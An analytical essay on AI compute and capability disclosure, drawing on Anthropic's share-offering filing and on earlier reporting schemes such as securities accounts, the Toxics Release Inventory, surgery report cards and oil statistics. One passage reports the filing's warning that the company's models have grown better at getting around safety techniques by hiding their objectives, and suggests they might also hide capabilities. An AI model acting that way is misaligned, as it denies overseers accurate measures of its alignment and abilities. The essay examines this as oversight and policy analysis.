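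The threat of lawsuits does more to keep the registration statement accurate. People who buy shares in the offering can sue the company over a material misstatement in it without having to prove that anyone meant to mislead them. Developers face nothing as strict when they publish a safety report or a blog post.

Anthropic made its registration statement public on October 26, almost five months after the SEC first saw a draft. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that a first amendment usually either answers the SEC's comments or updates the accounts. Anthropic's first amendment, on November 2, added third-quarter results. A second followed on November 10. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the midpoint.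 Outsiders therefore had four versions to compare within about three weeks.

### Spending on computing

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You compares that growth rate with about 3× a year at OpenAI.

The totals mostly confirmed what outsiders had already worked out from leaks. Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the filing, puts compute costs at 160% of that year's revenue, or about $7.3 billion, so the earlier estimate was about 7% too low.

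The split of compute between research and customers was more surprising. Serving customers took less than a third, even though revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Growth that fast could easily have made serving customers a larger cost than research, which the press reports had implied took about 60% of compute in 2025.

Spending is a poor guide to short-term changes in computing power. Anthropic's compute bill rose 77%, from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that about half of the third-quarter bill was for short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. So the amount of computing it bought probably rose by less than 77%.

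The same problem affects one of the indicators METR asked for in 2025, the ratio of research spending on compute to research spending on labor. Observers can calculate a rough company-wide version from the filing. Personnel cost $1.857 billion in the second quarter and $1.711 billion in the third, and the ratio of compute to personnel costs rose from 3.0 to 5.8. Anthropic had rented a lot of expensive computing at short notice, and its personnel costs fell because some stock options had finished vesting, so the higher ratio is only weak evidence that AI was doing more of the research.

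### Commitments to future computing

The October version left the total of Anthropic's future commitments blank, so readers had to add up the parts themselves. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at roughly $800 billion. The first amendment gave the total as $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

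About $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). That averages about $105 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion at the current rate. If spending kept growing fourfold each year, it would pass $105 billion within nine months. The commitments are therefore closer to a minimum than a forecast, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more.

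The dollar totals for Anthropic's announced computing deals aren't a firm minimum, because either side can cancel its deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese summary by 龙 of reporting by The Information. The summary lists at least 14.8 GW of capacity behind Anthropic's announced deals, compared with the 30 GW that OpenAI plans to have by 2030. These capacity figures are more useful for tracking capabilities than the dollar totals, because the contracts run from one to 20 years and cover different mixes of chips, power and buildings.

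### Converting the spending to FLOP

The third-quarter bill can be turned into an estimate of research compute:

FLOP = spending × research share ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

The number 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The calculation uses H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI defines by the H100's peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
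|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion | Anthropic's accounts |
| Research share | 50% | 60% | 70% | Guess based on the split for the first half of 2026 |
| Price per H100-equivalent hour | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.30 | Explained below |
| Utilization | 10% | 20% | 30% | Guess based on outside estimates for pre-training and reinforcement learning |
| Research compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | |

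The middle price, about $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, is based on OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. That implies it spent about $17 billion in 2025, when it had roughly a million H100-equivalents on average. The low price of $1.30 assumes that chips then became cheaper at the usual rate for a year.

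The high price estimate is based on Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. Clawdbytes (2026), summarizing work by Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Dividing the full $15 billion by Colossus 1's capacity alone gives $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, which overstates the price because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2. If Anthropic paid $5.70 for all its short-term compute and $2 for the rest, its average price was about $3.

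The filing helps outsiders narrow their estimates of Anthropic's compute. Without it, they could have started from Epoch AI's range of 0.84 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and assumed growth of about 4× a year, which gives 2.0 to 4.1 million by mid-August. The third-quarter bill implies 1.5 to 3.4 million. This is no more precise than the projection from Epoch AI's range, but using both reduces the range to 2.0 to 3.4 million.

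The filing's figure for the research share helps more. Without it, a reasonable guess for the share would have been anywhere from 30 to 70%, and the number of chips doing research could have been anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 million. With the filing, the range is 1.0 to 2.4 million, so the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest falls from nearly 5 to 2.4.

That improves estimates of research compute but helps little with estimates for individual models. Uncertainty about utilization still adds a factor of three, leaving a range of about 1.6 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the quarter. If final training runs took between 9.6 and 22.6% of this, as they did of research spending at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic's final runs that quarter used a total of between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That range runs from barely above the threshold in the state laws to about five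 times the estimate for Grok 4, still the largest known training run in July.

Anthropic could remove the uncertainty about price by publishing its hours of use for each type of chip. It almost certainly has the records, since Forlini describes software the company built to assign work to different chips.

### AI building AI, and what Anthropic left out

Anthropic's description of AI's role in its research is much vaguer than its financial accounts. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research. Any frontier developer could have written this warning. It gives no percentage, although PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note from earlier in the year, had put Claude's share of the company's production code above 80%.

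Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, which the company calls "closing the loop". By his account, the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. This is useful evidence of how Anthropic intends to use its research compute, but it doesn't show how far the company has got.

Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This should make outsiders a little more cautious about capability test results too, since a model that hides its objectives might also hide what it can do.

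The filing doesn't include parameter counts, training FLOP for any model, or test results for unreleased models. Investors can value the company reasonably well without these figures, and a securities filing is a poor place for sensitive technical facts because competitors can read it too.

### The November amendment

One risk factor did change in a way that matters to forecasters. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the first three public versions:

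| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterward. |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy. |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold. It removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. |

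Anthropic said it had based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. Its safety policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, provided that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

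The day before, Anthropic had stated in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company thinks its research is heading. There is also good reason to count expectations, because benchmark scores measure the results of past research, and a company that waited for them would take precautions too late.

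However, the statement omits nearly everything forecasters need to use it. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment but couldn't publish them because of Anthropic's redactions. Readers learned that the developer with the best data expected at least a doubling, but they couldn't check the forecast or plot it.

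The statement probably appeared in a securities filing for legal reasons. On November 2, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Once it decided that it had, keeping that sentence would have presented a past event as a possibility, just before buyers could sue over errors. METR had also published its assessment on November 5, which made the subject harder to omit. Meeting the threshold also affects the business, because the safety policy then calls for costly measures such as recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for security threats.

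No AI law would have required Anthropic to disclose this to the public. Zinner checked the company's newsroom and policy page around November 12 and found no separate announcement, though Anthropic had promised to publish more about acceleration soon. The share offering seems to have led Anthropic to disclose the information before its own safety process did.

The statement warrants some skepticism because a warning that AI is speeding up research also gives investors a reason to buy shares in the company that has the AI. Anthropic had more to gain from reporting a doubling in November than in August, when it said publicly that the factor was "less than" two. But METR, which was not selling shares, had independently concluded that progress was about twice as fast, so the incentive is probably not the main reason Anthropic reported a doubling.

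### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Its offering document was most useful to outsiders for estimating physical capacity. Epoch AI used it, along with company statements, to estimate the company's computing power, with the narrowest range for any of the five developers with the most computing power. Anthropic gave more detail about its spending, but those figures allow only a less precise estimate of its computing power. Companies have to describe data centers they own to investors as assets, but Anthropic mostly rents.

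But Epoch AI's estimate soon became a poor guide to what xAI could train. Colossus 1, which Anthropic agreed to rent in May, held almost half as many H100-equivalents as the central estimate for the whole company. An observer who counted all of SpaceX's chips would have credited xAI with computing power that a competitor was using.

Anthropic's rent payments also make SpaceX's accounts hard to interpret. In October SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, driven by its AI business, according to Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the industry. The payments, at up to $3.75 billion a quarter under the May deal alone, may account for much of that profit. A good quarter for SpaceX's AI business could therefore mean that its models are improving or that it is renting out some of its chips instead of using them to improve its models.

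Although Alphabet and Meta have filed quarterly accounts for many years, outsiders still know less about their AI compute than about Anthropic's. In its 2025 accounts, Alphabet grouped the cost of developing its general AI models with other corporate costs under "Alphabet-level activities". Meta reported results for its apps and its virtual-reality business, but not separately for its AI lab. This is why Epoch AI's ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are the widest of the five.

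Offering documents can list research compute separately, as those of the much smaller MiniMax and Z.ai did in January 2026. Using Epoch AI's data, Awesome Capital (2026) reports that compute for developing and training models made up 58% of Z.ai's spending in the first half of 2025. If Alphabet had to publish the same figure for DeepMind, outside observers would have to guess much less about DeepMind's research compute.

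### OpenAI and companies that haven't sold shares

OpenAI hasn't made a registration statement public. PitchBook reports that it filed on June 8, a week after Anthropic submitted its confidential draft, but Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in late October that observers now expected OpenAI's offering in 2027.

Outsiders have some of the same information about OpenAI, but only because of a leak and a lawsuit. The blogger Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Brockman's $50 billion figure came out in court. These figures are probably about as accurate as Anthropic's, but nobody has to update them next quarter, so observers can't count on getting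 newer ones.

A listing would at least make the reports regular, since public companies file accounts every quarter and have to update their risk factors when something material changes. But these filings may contain little bad news about models. Jia's *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* cites the Social Science Research Council's finding that about two-thirds of the AI disclosures in companies' urgent filings are positive. Model failures and changes to safety guardrails are underrepresented, and most of the filings use a voluntary category.

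A developer also decides whether and when to sell shares to the public. OpenAI, a leading developer since at least 2020, can put off the disclosure duties that come with a public offering for as long as private investors keep funding it. The companies with the most money can wait longest, and they can also afford the largest training runs.

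## What earlier mandatory reporting schemes achieved

US companies listed on a stock exchange have had to file regular accounts since 1934, and economists have argued for decades about whether the requirement did any good. Governments have also made factories report pollution, hospitals report deaths after surgery, banks report their balance sheets and oil companies report their inventories. These schemes usually gave outsiders better information, and several changed how companies behaved. But some companies and surgeons improved their figures without improving what the figures were meant to measure. The schemes built to follow trends have worked well for a long time, but they depend on stable units and many reporting companies. AI has only a few frontier developers and no agreed unit of capability.

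### Securities disclosure

Congress passed the main federal securities laws after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 covers new share offerings. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required listed companies to file audited accounts.

In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), the economist George Stigler tested whether the SEC's disclosure rules had helped buyers of new shares. He compared the prices of large new issues of industrial shares with the market over five years, using issues from 1923–28, before the SEC existed, and from 1949–55. After one year, the average new share had lost about 18% relative to the market in both periods. After five years, the earlier shares had lost more than 40% and the later ones about 30%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Stigler had "grave doubts" that the SEC had saved buyers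 of new shares "one dollar" after accounting for the costs of regulation.

The legal scholar Joel Seligman points out that Stigler ignored dividends and didn't match shares by how strongly they moved with the market. Stigler's published results also contained calculation errors. After he corrected them, the later shares did better in four of the five years, though some of the differences could have been chance.

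Stigler also found that the spread of first-year results had fallen by almost half. He suspected that regulation had kept young companies out of the market. His critics Irwin Friend and Edward Herman thought investors got fewer surprises because they knew more at the start. Both explanations are plausible, and Stigler's comparison can't distinguish between them because a depression and a world war came between the two periods he studied.

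In 1973 George Benston compared New York Stock Exchange companies that had voluntarily published their sales before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 with the 38% that had not. If mandatory disclosure was valuable, the law should have affected the second group's shares more. Benston found no such difference and concluded that the law had done investors little good.

Within months, Sommer (1973), an SEC commissioner, objected in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market* that Benston had looked at only one exchange, one year and one type of report. Investors usually know a company's earnings weeks before it files its annual report, so the price need not jump on the filing date. Sommer argued that the filing still matters because companies are more careful in their earlier announcements when they know they must file and can be sued over what they file. He also doubted that voluntary reporting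 would have been enough. In a sample of 70 companies that had to give the SEC a breakdown of earnings by line of business, only 45 also gave one to shareholders, and only 33 of those breakdowns resembled the filed version.

The most favorable evidence comes from 1964, when Congress extended the 1934 rules to larger companies whose shares traded through dealers instead of on an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared these companies with similar ones already under the rules. Between the first proposal and the date the law took effect, the shares of the most affected companies beat the others by 11.5 to 22.1%. They gained about 3.5% more in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply. Investors clearly valued the change, though some of the gain may have been money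 that insiders could no longer take from other shareholders rather than new wealth.

Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, used a sharper test to study the 1934 Act's effect on Benston's two groups. They measured how far share prices moved for a given amount of good or bad news, using only the few days around each earnings announcement. After the Act, prices responded more, especially for companies that had kept their sales secret. The effect was larger in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more. It also appeared immediately, although companies started publishing sales only gradually, which suggests that enforcement mattered more than the sales figure.

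This supports Sommer's argument fairly well but doesn't show that the law was worth its cost, because Binz and Graham had no good data on costs. The finding about enforcement is the most useful one for AI, because a developer that expects someone to check its quarterly report has a reason to be more careful in its blog posts too.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Another leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, followed eight months later. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that makes US factories report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release every year but doesn't limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each factory in the Toxics Release Inventory.

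The first figures came out in June 1989, and the political scientist James Hamilton later calculated that the companies named in them lost an average of $4.1 million in share value the day they were published. By 1999, reported releases of the original chemicals had fallen by about 45% from their 1988 level. Supporters of disclosure still cite this fall as one of its great successes.

It is less clear how much of the fall was real, because factories estimate their own releases and the EPA checks few of them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the declared figures with readings from EPA air monitors. The monitors didn't always show the large drops that factories declared. This is weak evidence of misreporting on its own, since monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and from plants that don't have to report.

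Their other test looked at the digits. In many sets of naturally varying numbers, the share that start with the digit d is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law. People who invent or casually round numbers tend to break it. Where the monitor readings had this kind of pattern, the declared releases should have had it too, but for lead and nitric acid they didn't. The method can't identify a dishonest factory, or distinguish lying from lazy estimation, but it is cheap and needs no cooperation from the companies.

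The lead figures seem to have become more accurate later. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) also used Benford's law, and describes the improvement as a puzzle. So a scheme with poor figures in its early years may still produce better ones later.

Counting chemicals by the pound also ignored how poisonous they were. A factory that replaced 1,000 pounds of a mild chemical with 100 pounds of a very poisonous one would have reported a 90% improvement. Similarly, an AI developer could report a smaller final training run after moving the work into data generation.

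The EPA later proposed loosening the rules to let factories with fewer than 5,000 pounds of a chemical file a short form, and it finalized a version of this in December 2006. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Logomasini, 2010), a brief for a think tank that favors less regulation, cites the EPA's estimate that the change would save 165,000 hours of paperwork and keep 99% of releases on the long form. But the other 1% could include everything released in a particular town, and the reports were meant for people in that town. Congress restored the old rule in 2009. Exempting small companies would do less harm in AI, at least for tracking the frontier, because the few largest developers do most of what forecasters want to measure.

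### Greenhouse gas reporting

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program resulted from a 2007 instruction from Congress, which wanted facility-level data for future climate policy. Large industrial facilities had to measure their emissions starting in 2010, and the EPA first published the results in January 2012.

This gap between measurement and publication helps researchers separate the effects of the two. A factory manager measuring emissions for the first time might cut them after seeing the number, even if nobody else saw it. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that facilities cut emissions by 7.9% after the figures became public, while measurement alone seemed to have no effect. The study concentrated on facilities whose emissions were largely unknown before, according to an earlier version (Tomar, 2022), so the estimate is less informative about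 companies that already published theirs.

Tomar found that the cuts came from facilities comparing themselves with their peers. He had expected pressure from investors, regulators and environmental groups to drive them, according to his university's account of the work (SMU Cox). A manager who learned that a similar plant emitted much less could see that improvement was possible. Managers seem to have cared because they worried about future legislation. In a post about the study, Tomar (2023) adds that disclosure aimed at investors could reduce emissions in other ways.

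The same comparison could be harmful in AI. A developer that finds it uses less research compute than its rivals has reason to buy more, whereas a cement plant that finds it emits more than its rivals has reason to cut emissions. Disclosure would then speed up the race between developers. The effect may be small, because leading developers already have a rough idea of each other's computing power. Even so, this risk is a better argument than trade secrecy for publishing ranges instead of exact figures and for delaying their publication.

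The program is also politically fragile. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the reporting requirement for most kinds of facility.

### Heart-surgery report cards

Death rates after heart surgery vary a lot between hospitals, and patients used to have no way to find out which hospitals were good. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but could account only for what the records contained.

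In a hypothetical case, a surgeon sees 100 patients who look the same in the records, but 80 have a 2% risk of dying in surgery and 20 have a 10% risk. Operating on all of them leads to 3.6 deaths on average. If the surgeon turns away 15 of the riskier patients, the published death rate falls from 3.6% to about 2.5%. But if patients who miss the operation have a 20% risk of dying, average total deaths rise from 3.6 to 5.1.

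Early researchers judged the New York scheme a success because deaths fell among patients who had the operation, but they didn't follow the patients surgeons might have avoided. To include those patients, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, used Medicare records of nearly 1.8 million older people who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, since surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in the other states.

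The share of heart-attack patients who got bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for all of the increase. Among sicker patients, meaning those who had been in the hospital in the year before the heart attack, the rate of returning to the hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but not significantly in another. Hospital spending also rose. When Dranove and colleagues used the older method of counting only people who had surgery, deaths appeared to fall by about one percentage point.

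This is consistent with a survey the study cites, in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

The report cards did some good. A growing share of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at difficult cases. The data cover at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues think the long-run effects could be better if weak surgeons give up the operation and others improve. As a remedy, they suggest reporting on everyone with the illness, whether or not they have surgery.

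That remedy applies directly to AI. Reports should cover every training run above a threshold and every model in serious internal use, including failures, so that a developer can't make its record look better by choosing what to release or test.

### Bank call reports

Policymakers wanted the inventory and the report cards to change behavior. The United States started bank reports mainly so supervisors would know the banks' condition, which is closer to what AI forecasters need.

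The national banking laws of the 1860s let private banks issue paper money, and the government needed to know whether the banks were sound. At first, banks reported on fixed dates, so they could make their books look better beforehand. In 1869 Congress told the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, to call for at least five reports a year (hence the name "call report"), each for a past date he chose.

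More than 4,000 insured banks file a report every quarter covering their loans, deposits, securities, income and losses. The forms come with detailed instructions for each line, and banks have to file within about a month. Regulators publish most of the figures for each bank by name but keep their own ratings of the banks secret.

João Granja (2018), in *Disclosure Regulation in the Commercial Banking Industry*, studied the spread of disclosure rules for state banks in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. States adopted the rules at different times, so he could compare states that had them with states that didn't yet. Requirements to publish accounts in local newspapers were associated with more stable banks and a more developed banking industry. States may have adopted the rules when their banks were already improving, so the evidence is decent but not conclusive.

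Report dates are predictable again, and banks still adjust their books for them. Linda Allen and Anthony Saunders found in 1992 that large banks temporarily increased their assets at the end of the quarter. Regulators partly address this by also asking for quarterly averages, and an AI rule should do the same. If a developer had to report how it divided its chips between research and customers on March 31, it could change the division for that day, but a quarterly total would be much harder to manipulate.

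The reports can also contain a warning that too few people act on. At the end of 2022, bonds that Silicon Valley Bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its books showed, and its total equity was only about $16 billion. Anyone could have worked this out from public figures, but most depositors paid no attention until March 2023, when they tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day and the bank failed. More disclosure therefore wouldn't have helped much, and quarterly reports were far too slow for such a fast run.

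### Energy statistics after the 1973 oil shock

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States. Within months the world price had roughly quadrupled, and drivers were waiting in long lines for gasoline. Federal officials had to decide how to share out the remaining fuel, but they depended largely on oil companies and the industry's trade association for figures on stocks, imports and refining. Many people suspected the companies of holding back supplies to raise prices, and the government couldn't convincingly confirm or deny this because the companies had supplied the data.

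Regulators of frontier AI are in a similar position today, except that they have fewer figures.

In 1974 Congress gave a new energy agency the power to require data, and in 1977 it set up the Energy Information Administration (EIA) inside the Department of Energy. By law, the EIA can publish its statistics and analysis without any other official's approval. It surveys producers, refiners, and pipeline and storage companies, some of them every week, and publishes mainly totals by product and region.

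Traders respond to these figures, which is the clearest sign that the figures contain real information. Scott Linn and Zhen Zhu found in 2004 that natural gas futures prices became much more volatile when the weekly storage report came out. That November, one company's clerical error distorted the national storage figure, even though the figure is based on data from many companies, and gas prices jumped before anyone corrected it.

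Congress also wanted audited data on the largest energy companies' finances, so the EIA built a reporting system for them. In 2011 Congress cut the agency's budget by 14%, and the EIA suspended both the audits and the annual report based on them. It kept publishing the weekly stock figures. Traders would have noticed within days if those had stopped, but the financial report had fewer regular users.

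### Publishing totals and keeping company figures secret

Statistics agencies often promise companies that they will publish only totals. This makes companies more willing to answer honestly, and the public needs only the total for most purposes. For example, someone planning for winter needs to know how much heating oil the region has, but doesn't need to know which tanks hold it.

A published total can reveal the figures behind it. If only one company refines oil in a state, the state total is that company's figure. If two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. Agencies therefore usually require at least three companies behind each published number.

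Even three may not be enough if one is much larger than the rest. A common safeguard, the p-percent rule, considers how closely the second-largest company could estimate the largest. The agency publishes the total only if

T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ p × x₁

where T is the total, x₁ and x₂ are the two largest companies' figures, and p is a safety margin that the agency keeps secret. The left side is what all the smaller companies contribute together. The larger this is compared with x₁, the less the second company learns by subtracting.

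Withholding one number can require an agency to withhold others. If a table gives the national total and 49 of the 50 states, anyone can calculate the missing state, so the agency has to leave out at least one more. When few companies report, it may have to withhold much of the table. The EIA doesn't apply these protections to some of its petroleum surveys, and it warns companies on the forms that a knowledgeable person may be able to estimate what they reported.

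### Three developers and a subtraction

Suppose a country has three frontier developers, and an agency publishes their total research compute every quarter. In units of 10²⁷ FLOP, developer A used 6, B used 3 and C used 1, so the published total is 10.

B subtracts its own 3 and learns that A and C together used 7. If outsiders could already estimate each developer's figure to within a factor of two, B knows that C used between 0.5 and 2, so A must have used between 5 and 6.5.

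An ordinary observer can't do this because B's figure is also uncertain. The table compares what each of them learns about A:

| Who is estimating A's compute | Before the total | After the total |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 3 to 12 | 3 to 8 |
| Developer B | 3 to 12 | 5 to 6.5 |
| Developer B, if C publishes its own figure | 3 to 12 | Exactly 6 |

So the published total hides A's figure from the public reasonably well but hardly hides it from B, the competitor A was most worried about. Under the p-percent rule with a margin of 20%, the agency would have withheld the total, because the smaller companies would need to contribute at least 1.2 and C contributed only 1.

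The last row is quite realistic, because a developer that sells shares may have to publish figures that its private rivals don't, as Anthropic did with its compute spending. Once C's figure is public, A and B can each subtract it and their own figure from the total to get the other's.

Adding smaller companies to the total barely helps. If ten more developers each used 0.1, the total would rise to 11. If B could also estimate their combined use to within a factor of two, it could still estimate A's use at between 4 and 7.

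Wide bands work better. If the agency said only that the total was between 8 and 16, B would learn that A and C together used between 5 and 13. After allowing for C's use, B could place A's only between 3 and 12.5, which is no better than what B knew before. The public would still learn something, because the original estimates allowed a total anywhere from 5 to 20. But bands hide short-term changes. A total growing fourfold a year would move up a band only every six months.

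The other option is to delay disclosure. Rivals would learn little about a developer's current plans from year-old compute figures, and forecasters could still use the figures to measure the long-run growth rate. But forecasters couldn't use them to notice that growth had suddenly doubled, which is what they most want to know at the moment.

The industry-wide totals that Chan and colleagues suggest publishing would therefore need bands, a delay, or both. With bands this wide, the agency might as well consider publishing a separate band for each developer. That would reveal somewhat more about each company, but it would be much more useful to outsiders, and no developer could gain an advantage by subtracting its own figure from the total.

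### Why some schemes improve and others decay

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared 18 disclosure schemes, including corporate accounts, toxic releases and restaurant hygiene grades. They found that disclosure works only when people use the facts in a decision they already make, and the company notices and cares. Los Angeles County, for example, requires restaurants to put a large letter grade by the entrance. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat, and the owner sees customers leave because of a C.

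Many schemes weaken over time for political reasons. Governments usually create them after a crisis, when the public is paying attention. Later, a few companies still bear the costs every year, while the benefits are spread among many people who hardly notice them. The companies have good reason to lobby for exemptions, and almost nobody else has enough at stake to oppose them.

Fung, Graham and Weil think reporting schemes improve when organized groups use and defend the data. Investors and analysts do this for company accounts. Community groups did it for mortgage lending figures, which they used to challenge banks that neglected poor and minority neighborhoods. It also helps if some of the reporting companies benefit, perhaps because their competitors have to face the same questions.

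In the examples above, the reporting schemes with more users mostly lasted longer. Supervisors use call reports constantly and traders wait for the weekly energy figures, and both have survived for decades. The EIA's audited financial reports had fewer users and ended with a budget cut. The toxics inventory is a less clear case, because the EPA loosened its reporting requirements in 2006, but it had enough support in Congress to get them restored.

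By this standard, the federal compute reporting requirement that President Trump revoked in 2025 was very weak. It was new and the reports were confidential, so no outside group had come to depend on them. Confidentiality makes developers more willing to report, but it also leaves no outside users to complain if the reports stop. A confidential scheme probably needs to publish something regularly, even something crude, to survive a change of government.

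The costs of mandatory reporting would also be extremely concentrated in AI, since a handful of very rich companies would bear nearly all of them. However, OpenAI has asked for some mandatory reporting, and any developer that already publishes has an obvious interest in making its rivals publish too.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson from surgical reporting applies best to AI developers. A rule has to cover a set of cases that the reporting company can't choose, however many companies there are and however capability is measured. Declared figures also need to be checked against something physical. Power use can provide that check for AI, as the EPA's air monitors did for emissions, although it can't show what the chips were doing.

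The methods used for oil statistics would suit compute much better than capability. A barrel of oil is the same unit now as it was in 1974, and a FLOP at a given numerical precision is also a fixed unit. An agency could therefore run a compute series much as the US Energy Information Administration runs its oil series, if it could protect the confidential data of the few companies reporting. Capability has no fixed unit, and new tests keep replacing old ones.

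A consumer price index is a better model for capability. The things people buy also change, so statisticians price the old and new goods in the same period and link the two series. Overlapping AI tests would work the same way. But AI tests have no common unit like money. If models improve quickly at mathematics and slowly at running a business, there is no natural way to decide how much each should count, so the overall trend will depend partly on the weights someone chooses.

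It will also be hard to tell whether an AI disclosure rule has worked. Tomar had data on thousands of facilities, and Dranove and colleagues had millions of patient records and 48 states without the New York or Pennsylvania report cards. A rule for frontier developers would cover perhaps five to ten companies, all at once, leaving no comparison group. The industry also changes substantially every couple of years, so a change in any company's behavior could have many causes.

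One advantage of a rule meant for tracking is that its aim, making outsiders better informed, can be measured. Before the first reports are due, an agency could ask forecasters to estimate each developer's compute and next test results. It could then score those estimates against the developers' confidential reports, and repeat this every year. If the forecasters' errors didn't shrink relative to their errors on figures that developers still kept secret, the agency would have good reason to change what it publishes.

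## Deciding who sees the information and checking that it is true

A disclosure rule has to specify who receives each figure. A figure that would help rivals if it were public can go instead to a regulator, or to an outside evaluator who publishes only conclusions. But fewer people can then notice errors, so the rule also needs a way to check confidential figures.

### Who needs which facts

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training. They also promised to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, but didn't settle which details those were. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) considers eight kinds of information that a company could share before a large training run. Sharing them would take little extra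 work, because a company already has to know when and where it will train a model and how much computing it will use.

Belfield leaves open most of the choices between publishing information and sharing it confidentially, because each depends on weighing the commercial harm against the public benefit. The table shows one reasonable way to make these choices. Its last three rows are additions that matter for capability trends.

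| Information | Public | Regulator | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | After the run | In advance | In advance, to plan tests |
| Training compute | A band | Exact total, with chip-hours | Exact total |
| Training data | Size band; overlap with test questions | Types of data, such as biological sequences; protection against tampering | Enough access to search for test questions |
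| Expected capability | The risk tier the developer expects to reach | The forecast and its range | The data behind the forecast |
| Monitoring during training | A summary | The full plan | A chance to test whether it works |
| Computing clusters | Owner and power capacity | Location and use | What the assessment requires |
| Security | Whether it meets a stated standard | The standard's details and the measures taken | What the assessment requires |
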